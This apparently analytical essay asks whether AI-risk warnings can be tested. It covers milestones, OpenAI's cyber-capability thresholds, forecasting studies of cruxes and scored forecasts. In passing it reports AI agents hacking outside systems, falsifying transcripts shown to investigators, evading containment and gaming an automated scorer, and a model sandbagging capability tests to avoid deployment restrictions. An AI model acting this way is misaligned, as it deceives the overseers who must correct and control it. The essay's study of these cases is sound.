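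A pause can also leave the total amount of work almost unchanged. On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and moved it to more secure systems. In the next week the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Shifting the work to other models is reasonable if the danger was specific to Astra, but it would not have given society much more time if the danger lay in AI research generally.

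Governments moved more slowly. Australia set up a taskforce about 14 weeks after the Medicare break-in and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. In late September, President Trump agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reported that he also said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House a few days later was voluntary.

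### How far the year counts against the argument

If the strong version is a claim about every serious danger from AI, the events of 2026 refute it. People saw AI agents break into real organisations, traced what the agents had done and published detailed accounts before anything irreversible happened. OpenAI's warning also helped Anthropic, which began looking for similar incidents two days after the announcement. Anthropic's newest model stopped after identifying its target as a real organisation, unlike the two older models. Anthropic warned against reading much into three cases, but they are compatible with models improving.

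Defenders of the strong version can reply that these failures were not the kind it is about. An AI system trying to take power would have a reason to hide from people, but these agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. It called the episode an "outlier scenario", in which very persistent models met impossible tasks and influenced one another. A commenter on Cotra's post thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task.

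If the July attack does not resemble the fatal failure, though, advocates can't also cite it as evidence that the fatal failure is coming. Cotra avoids this inconsistency by treating the attack as a real precursor, which she says feels "more than 50%" of the way to an AI takeover, and arguing that the next one may be harder to see. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated showed a command other than the one the agent had run. The investigators discovered the agents' extensive efforts to manipulate these records only on their second-to-last day. Agents that wanted to fool people could have used the same techniques to do so. She is therefore not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late. Her account combines the two versions, since people get warnings for a while and then stop getting them.

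Readers of her post questioned whether this could happen so quickly. One listed ways that an AI might take over, from robots to biological weapons, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another understood her to mean that only a first step would be possible by then, in which agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her "50%" is an impression with no defined scale, so it adds little to her argument. The argument about hiding is stronger, because the investigators saw the agents developing methods for it.

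The weak version fits the year's events much better. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Nobody could have made OpenAI stop on 27 June, and the company itself chose to begin the pauses in July and September. A company under more commercial pressure, or with less embarrassing publicity, might not have paused.

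Outsiders also depended on the company for their evidence. OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They accepted no payment and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* still objected to the terms and suggested that the law should require independent investigations of sufficiently severe incidents.

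Critics can fairly reply to the weak version that *D* can shrink. It was long in the summer partly because nobody had expected agents to behave like this, and in September a monitor caught an escape that OpenAI might have missed in May. If people learn this quickly from each failure, then waiting for evidence and responding well may be enough for dangers that start small. But the monitoring that shortened *D* would have cost about the same before the attack, and a modest early investment might have prevented the break-in. The year's events therefore support building monitoring early, and deciding in advance who may stop a test, more clearly than they support restricting AI development as a whole.

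### Which observations would settle it

The strong version is about failures that people do not see, so more incidents like July's would not decide between it and its rivals. Companies could use drills to test whether their staff would miss such failures. Some employees would tell an agent to hide inside a sealed copy of the company's systems without informing the monitoring staff, and outside evaluators would time how long those staff took to find it. OpenAI already plans automated probes and decoys to check whether its detection works. If staff kept finding such agents within minutes as models became more capable, advocates would have much less reason to expect an invisible danger. If agents stayed hidden for weeks, a lack of detected incidents would be poor evidence of safety.

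The weak version predicts that later reviews will keep finding old incidents. Such reviews found Anthropic's break-ins and the Medicare access, whereas live monitoring caught the September escape. A useful measure would be the share of all known incidents that a company noticed within a day. If that share rose towards 100 per cent through 2027, and better tools for searching old records found nothing serious, the claim that people notice too late would be wrong for this kind of danger. The measure would have to include incidents at several companies, because most of the detailed evidence so far comes from two.

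Cotra's forecast can be tested sooner. She wrote at the end of August 2026 that AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, persistent operation inside an AI company in six months, by the end of February 2027. If drills in March show that the best agents are far from able to do this, she should become less worried. If the drills show that agents can do it, people should expect fewer visible warnings from then on and be suspicious of any fall in reported incidents until detection improves.

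## Milestones that state in advance when to act

Cotra's forecast gives people a date on which to become more or less worried, but it doesn't commit anyone to act. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government names a dangerous capability before any model has it, the test that would detect it, and the safeguard it will require if a model passes. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever pass can accept the commitment too, because if they are right, it would involve little more than the testing.

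Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by a 2025 summit in France. That December, Karnofsky (2024) described six capabilities that might warrant such commitments in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*.

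### From tripwire to response

The primer's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

To test for this directly, researchers would ask determined novices to make the weapon with a model's help and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers use substitutes. Novices can do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. A human expert can stand in for a future model over chat, which shows where novices get stuck. The most common test asks the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering them is much easier than advising on a real weapon, so a model that does badly probably lacks the dangerous ability,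 but a model that does well may lack it too.

Because the tests are indirect, Karnofsky recommends a safety margin, so that the developer acts when results suggest the capability is near. The margin also has to cover preparation time. If a capability doubles every *d* days and the safeguard takes *L* days to build, the developer must start when the model reaches

danger level × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

Suppose AI agents would become dangerous once they could finish tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the length of tasks they can finish keeps doubling every 129 days, as METR estimates. Work on a safeguard that takes a year to build would have to start when agents can finish tasks of about 5.6 hours, and work on one that takes five years when they can finish tasks of about eight seconds. Milestones therefore suit safeguards that take months to build. Advocates of a secure data centre that takes five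 years to build have to justify starting it without a useful milestone.

Once the tripwire is reached, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both should not release or even store the model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. A red team checks the safeguards by trying to break them, and approves them only if it fails. Karnofsky suggests the team could come from outside the company, for example a government institute.

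### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. An internal committee reviews the evidence, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

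Models can fall short of a threshold, and some have. In November 2025 OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below the High threshold, but expected models to cross it "in the near future". It judged the next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High too. The forecast came true, or nearly so, within three months.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex might be High | Released it the same day, monitored conversations for misuse, and required identity checks from people who often used its riskier hacking functions |
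| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored all its agents |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Judged it safe to release, with the most advanced hacking functions limited at first to a small group of testers |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the February decision. OpenAI had found that past cyber incidents with severe harm all required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested for each of these skills, and considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. It solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while GPT-5.2-Codex had solved eight. The older model had fallen short on consistency, but it scored 87 per cent on that test, against 90 for the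 newer one. If that test made the difference, whether a model needed the safeguards depended on a handful of attempts.

In tests by an outside firm, Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor at attacking networks but slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and it solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the model the first that "hits 'high'". A month later OpenAI applied the same kind of safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

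In August the evidence was again thin at first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave positive evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed the previous model on this test and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

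This is a good use of a precautionary trigger, because OpenAI tightened security on weak evidence and then looked for stronger evidence. But it did not apply the halt rule as strictly as the rule's wording might suggest. In February, OpenAI had brought in all the safeguards for High because it could not rule out High. When it could not rule out Critical in August, it did not stop all development, and it let Astra's training continue where the training met the new controls. On 28 August, four days before it called Astra Critical, it restarted the large training run it had paused.

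OpenAI can answer that the halt was only meant to last until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it had done so. Even then, it wrote the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but in August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. It is also hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to the slowdown, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the Hugging Face attack and the test results as reasons for it.

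### Developers who move their own thresholds

When Karnofsky wrote his primer, Anthropic had promised to pause deployment and development whenever necessary to keep its safety commitments. In February 2026 the company rewrote that policy and dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Sceptics who had accepted the promise as proof that the company's warnings had testable consequences would have reason to feel cheated, as would advocates who had relied on it.

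OpenAI changed its thresholds too. The 2023 version of its framework tracked persuasion, and a model would reach the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interests. The 2025 version dropped the category because OpenAI thought persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Dropping the category removed a useful test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion.

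Revising a threshold can be reasonable. OpenAI stopped treating nuclear weapons as a main category partly because it could not fully study the risk without classified information, and because fissile material is hard to get. But the timing matters, because if a developer changes a threshold when a model is about to cross it, people may suspect that the developer wanted to avoid the result. A change made long before any model comes near the threshold may instead reflect something the developer learned.

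Some rules are also so vague that it is hard to tell whether they have been broken. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the 2025 version as clearly better than the old one, but said that its sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's leaders have to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and an outsider would struggle to show that they had judged wrongly.

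### Tests that can no longer rule anything out

Critics fairly object that the phrase "cannot rule out" lets a lack of evidence trigger action, much as "You can't prove it won't happen" does. The problem is worse the more often models below High pass the tests. Suppose someone estimates a 20 per cent chance that a new model is High, and every High model passes all three of OpenAI's tests. A pass then raises the estimate to 33 per cent if half of the models below High also pass, but only to 21 per cent if 95 per cent of them do.

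Both passes would trigger the same safeguards, although the second provides almost no evidence. As models improve, they outgrow the easier tests, and a developer that doesn't replace those tests will never be able to rule anything out. A 21 per cent chance of real danger may be enough to justify identity checks on a few users. Halting development costs far more and needs better evidence, so there is a good argument for requiring a positive finding before the most expensive responses.

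A failed test can also mislead. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry, and in some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's policy is either to find a test that overcomes such behaviour or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. It also counts refusals as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both practices keep the company from underestimating a model, but they also make it harder to find a model safe.

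### What would loosen the rules

If a rule can only tighten, evidence that the danger is lower than expected cannot change it. OpenAI's framework gives negative results some effect, because the internal committee can recommend no further action for a model that stays below the framework's thresholds. But the framework doesn't specify any test result that would lead the company to withdraw existing safeguards or raise a threshold that had proved too low.

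OpenAI's framework allows lower safeguards in one situation. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, it may reduce its own safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The clause applies when the world has become more dangerous, so it doesn't help a sceptic who wants to know what evidence of safety would count.

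Individual models gain freedom as evidence about them accumulates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model starts in a sealed environment and must pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees use it for practical work and another before the public uses it. The company justified its rule against live internet access during training by citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. That implies the rule could end if these improved, but OpenAI did not say how much improvement would be enough.

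Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to a general condition for loosening limits in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. They gave no figure for that confidence and did not name anyone to judge it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a message quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

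The OpenAI proposal favoured basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. TechCrunch reported that outsiders could not verify the company's figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Rules based on training compute have already missed gains of this kind.

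Experience after a release could also justify loosening the rules, but it is hard to interpret. If a year passed after Astra's release without a catastrophic cyberattack, OpenAI could credit its safeguards, while a critic could say the danger had never existed. Better evidence would come from a comparably capable model that spread without safeguards. If a year of unrestricted use led to no severe attacks, the Critical threshold would look too low. A developer could commit in advance to that interpretation and name the safeguards it would then drop.

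### The sceptics' own warning system

Narayanan and Kapoor also want measured thresholds. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which organises tests of AI agents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they announced a plan to develop HAL into an early warning system that would help people see when agents had crossed capability thresholds for transformative effects in various domains. They want it to measure the present rather than predict the future, because the two sides disagree even about things they could observe today, such as how fast AI is spreading.

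The plan makes their position easier to test, because they accept that crossing these thresholds would make their thesis much harder to defend. They regard each threshold as necessary for a large effect on society but not always sufficient, because institutions change slowly. If agents crossed the threshold for legal work, their thesis would be supported if law firms changed little over the next five years, and heavily undermined if the firms reorganised within a year.

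Their announcement did not list the thresholds or set a deadline for effects to follow. Without a deadline, they could keep attributing a lack of effects to slow institutions indefinitely.

### A milestone that could answer the charge

The examples so far all lack something that a milestone needs if it is to count for or against a warning.

| | Deadline | Measurable test | Who judges | If models cross it | If they do not |
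|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber levels | None | Yes, plus judgement | OpenAI | More safeguards, or a halt | No added safeguards |
| OpenAI's November proposal | None | Perplexity and other tests | Not named | Developers must show that safeguards are sufficient | Development continues |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's plan | None | Tests of AI agents | The sceptics themselves | Strain on their thesis | Not stated |

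A missing deadline is the easiest fault to overlook. Without a deadline, a model staying below the threshold is never evidence that the person who gave the warning was wrong.

A complete milestone might work like this, with illustrative numbers. Every January and July, a government institute tests each leading company's best models, including unreleased ones, against 20 well-defended computer systems it chose in secret. If any model breaks into ten or more without help before the end of 2027, every company must check the identity of customers who use its models' hacking functions. If no model breaks into more than two by then, companies may drop the checks they already make, and the institute stops testing for two years. If the result is in between, the existing rules stay and the tests continue.

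If advocates and critics wrote down their probabilities beforehand, the result would be evidence about the arrival premise for one capability, but it would not show whether anyone would use that capability to cause a catastrophe.

Such a rule would also give companies a new reason to test their models badly. Bad testing may already let them avoid extra safeguards, and under this rule it could also let them drop existing ones. The institute would therefore need versions of the models that don't refuse hacking requests, and enough time and skilled staff to get the best performance out of them.

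## Near-term questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI wrote down how particular events by 2030 would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change each person's mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024) and later in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

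The institute chose both groups for their disagreement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. All 11 had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament moved neither side much. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected each of them to give a figure above 10 per cent. It began looking for them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety and also paid for the project.

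Because so few people took part and they were picked this way, the gap between the groups doesn't show how experts in general are divided. The concerned group also came largely from one professional circle, so evidence that would reassure its members might not convince other worried people.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including essays by Karnofsky, and question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Pairs of opponents held about 35 moderated calls, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux here was a question whose answer would change a person's view on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

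Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on the best 33, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated the probability of a yes, and the probability of a catastrophe given a yes. The researchers then used the rule on expected evidence to calculate the probability of a catastrophe given a no, so no participant could claim that both answers would make them more worried.

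### Two months of argument

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the political response to AI risk that spring, so the news probably changed their minds at least as much as their opponents did.

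Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. At the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and its list closely resembled that side's own. Both groups agreed with Andreessen that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

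Other adversarial collaborations have changed more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the forecasters mostly talked, which, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, gave them little new evidence about what AI will do.

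### How much an answer is worth

To compare the questions, the researchers used a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects an answer to change their belief. One of their examples is a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2 per cent. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The weighted average returns the starting belief:

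0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

A question has a high value of information when the two later beliefs are far apart and both answers have a real chance. The researchers score this on a logarithmic scale, so that a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent can count for more than one from 15 to 18. Their published figures match the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p*, entropy is

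*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

and the value of information is *H* of the present belief minus the average *H* of the two later ones. The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens and bring *H* to zero.

By this measure, the event in the example is worth only about 5 per cent of a perfect answer, even though it could cut the person's estimate by three-quarters. Such a low value was typical. For the median concerned participant, the most informative question in the set was worth 5.3 per cent, and for the median sceptic 9.5 per cent.

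The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer together two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down "in the wild". It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question ranked first for only seven.

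| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two people's chances of a yes into a single figure of about 22 per cent. Weighted by that figure, the last two gaps average about 21.7 points. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 per cent, which they express as a gap of 21.48 points.

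If the answer were yes, this pair would move further apart, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. They expect to converge only because a no is more likely, and after a no the concerned participant would do nearly all of the moving. The researchers did not find a crux that would bring both sides to a figure in the middle.

### What would reassure the concerned group

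The concerned participants named several events that would make them much less worried. The table gives each group's median for some of the events in the study. The starting medians were 25 per cent for the concerned group and 0.1 per cent for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
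| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| A capable language model provably never describes violence | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.10% |
| International agreements enforce a pause of six months or more | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.0% |
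| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two incidents | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

These answers show that not everyone who worries about AI holds an unfalsifiable view. The participants named observations that could come before any catastrophe and gave some of them a real chance of happening. A fall from 25 to 6 per cent could also change which policies a person supports. Proving that a model will never describe violence is a good example of a specific test, because several participants said such a proof would show that researchers had come to understand language models much better.

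The most reassuring events have a weakness as tests, though, because a critic couldn't independently check whether they should count. The concerned team would choose the experts who decide whether alignment has a solution, and all five researchers in the second row work on alignment. A critic who distrusts these people would have to wait for them to say they are reassured, and could only then hold them to the numbers.

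People may also misjudge how they will react. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their risk estimates very little, yet several then lowered their estimates because policymakers had begun paying attention. Their predictions of how they would react if AI killed people in two incidents were also unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such incidents would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 per cent. After an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17 per cent, below the group's starting estimate. One participant gave 90 per cent and another gave 6.

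The disagreement within the concerned group may also help explain why critics think advocates treat every result as confirmation. Some members said they would worry more if METR found dangerous abilities, because that would mean powerful AI was closer. Others said they would worry less, because it would show that testers were catching such abilities in time. By the rule on expected evidence, those who would worry less should worry slightly more if METR finds nothing. So whatever METR finds, someone in the group will have a reason to be more alarmed, and a critic who treats the group as one person will think nothing can refute its view. Critics can avoid this by asking each advocate separately, before the results are known, which findings would worry them more.

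### What 2030 would leave unsettled

If the best shared question closes only about a twentieth of the gap, most of the disagreement about 2100 will probably remain in 2030. Critics are partly right, since someone who shares the concerned group's view of this century can live through several uneventful years and lower their estimate only a little. For example, the median concerned participant would go from 25 to about 23 per cent if METR found none of the abilities by the end of 2030.

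The sceptics' view is just as hard to test in that time. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a one in ten chance that they will ever raise their estimate above 1 per cent, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1 per cent. Kokotajlo's point about symmetry therefore applies to the next few years, when new evidence can't do much to favour either side.

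One difficulty is that the two sides look for different evidence. The sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters came to see a much higher risk, and the concerned group from whether the five alignment researchers came to see a lower one. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers entirely, so the answer to the second question would be expected to widen the gap for the median pair by about 10 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared.

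Some popular topics in the debate would change almost nobody's estimate of the risk. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4 per cent a year, or if a law required AI systems to be tested before deployment. But if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four would not change them. Those who would lower their estimates thought that such growth would show people could control powerful AI.

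The study doesn't show that evidence before 2030 is useless. The researchers asked about one event at a time, so they could not say how much several surprises together would change anyone's estimate. The participants also estimated the risk by 2100, while a decision to prepare early depends on how much warning there will be and how long preparation takes. Evidence of more warning or faster preparation could justify a later start, even if both groups kept their estimates for 2100.

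### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of harms caused by AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these harms first happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
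| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 per cent because medians need not add up.)

The groups agree in the last row partly because it combines very different harms. The median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12 per cent in the concerned group and 0.02 per cent among the sceptics. The sceptics still did not think AI was safe. They also gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, about the same as the concerned group's 88 per cent. They expected the change to be slower because they thought robots would lag behind software and some important tasks would still need people. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in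 the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

For early preparation, this dispute is largely about the arrival premise. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2100 has good reason to delay expensive safeguards, since people will know much more by then. But a 7.6 per cent risk this century is high enough to justify cheap ones, and several sceptics described their own figures as worrying. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

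### The 2030 questions in late 2026

The best shared question still seems to be open. In 2025, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to replicate on its own in the way the question describes. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success on its tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but that models were unlikely to manage the whole sequence in real conditions. The Hugging Face attack came closer, because the agents took over outside systems and got around OpenAI's first attempt to contain them, but they did not survive once OpenAI decided to stop them. Cotra's forecast that agents could run a hidden, lasting operation was for the end of February 2027.

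The answer will depend heavily on how strictly the judges read the question. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the rest for models that run on specialised hardware, and said meeting it would take a team of human engineers. A model might therefore do well on separate tests of replication for years before anybody could answer yes.

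The answer to another of the sceptics' most informative questions may already be yes. The question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems, which had cost at least $10 million to build, after the system showed power-seeking behaviour. Autonomous hacking counts as power-seeking under the question's criteria. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which would qualify if the model cost that much. The median concerned participant gave this a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2030 and the median sceptic gave it 5 per cent, so a yes would favour the concerned group's forecast by six to one.

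A yes would do much less to settle the larger dispute. The median sceptic said a yes would put their estimate of the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent. A sceptic could also argue that these agents were trying to cheat on a test and were not seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. A worried person reading such a question imagines an AI resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that meets the criteria on a technicality. When the event happens, they can still disagree about whether it was the one they had in mind.

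No new forecasts from the 22 participants appear to have come out, so nobody can yet compare how they said they would react to such events with how they actually reacted. Asking them again now would be an easy and useful test.

### Later searches for cruxes

Better questions might close more of the gap. In a related project called conditional trees, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed AI experts to find events that would be informative about extinction by 2100. It aimed to arrange these events in branches, so that a forecaster could say how a second event would matter if the first had already happened. Eight forecasters then estimated how much each event would change their minds. On average, the 2030 questions from the interviews were nine times as informative as the AI questions with the most activity on two forecasting platforms.

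That result rests on the judgement of eight people, and nine times a small amount of information may still be small. But it suggests that the public has been following the wrong questions, and that better ones could reduce some of the disagreement expected to last beyond 2030.

Other opponents have looked for common ground without calculating anything. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by Kokotajlo, some of his colleagues on the *AI 2027* scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of AGI existed, that such AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future, and that alignment is unsolved.

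That leaves the arrival premise as one of their main disagreements and makes the sceptics' position easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept in a joint text that their thesis would not apply to AI if strong AGI arrived soon. The two sides could still disagree about whether a given system counted as strong AGI, as the forecasters could about METR's findings. They did not need to settle this to agree on some precautions, including more transparency from AI companies, outside audits, and governments that can keep track of the industry.

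## Scored forecasts, bets and prediction markets

Once a forecast's deadline has passed, anyone can check it, and if the forecaster stated a probability, anyone can score it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain and right scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

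In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

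| Forecast | Score, given that AI won gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| An even guess, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A single question is weak evidence of skill because events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions. The score also rewards honesty, since a person who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* should expect a score worse by (*p* − *q*)² than if they had stated *q*.

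Nobody can score a forecast of extinction that comes true, and a forecast for 2100 that proves wrong takes decades to check. Shorter deadlines help little. If humanity survives to 2030, someone who gave extinction by then a 1 per cent chance will score 0.0001 and someone who gave it one in a million will score practically 0. That difference would be too small to notice among their scores on other questions.

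### Why a market misprices extinction

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. If a "yes" share costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event has more than a 30 per cent chance can expect to profit by buying one. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower can buy a "no" share for 70 cents. These trades move the price towards the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

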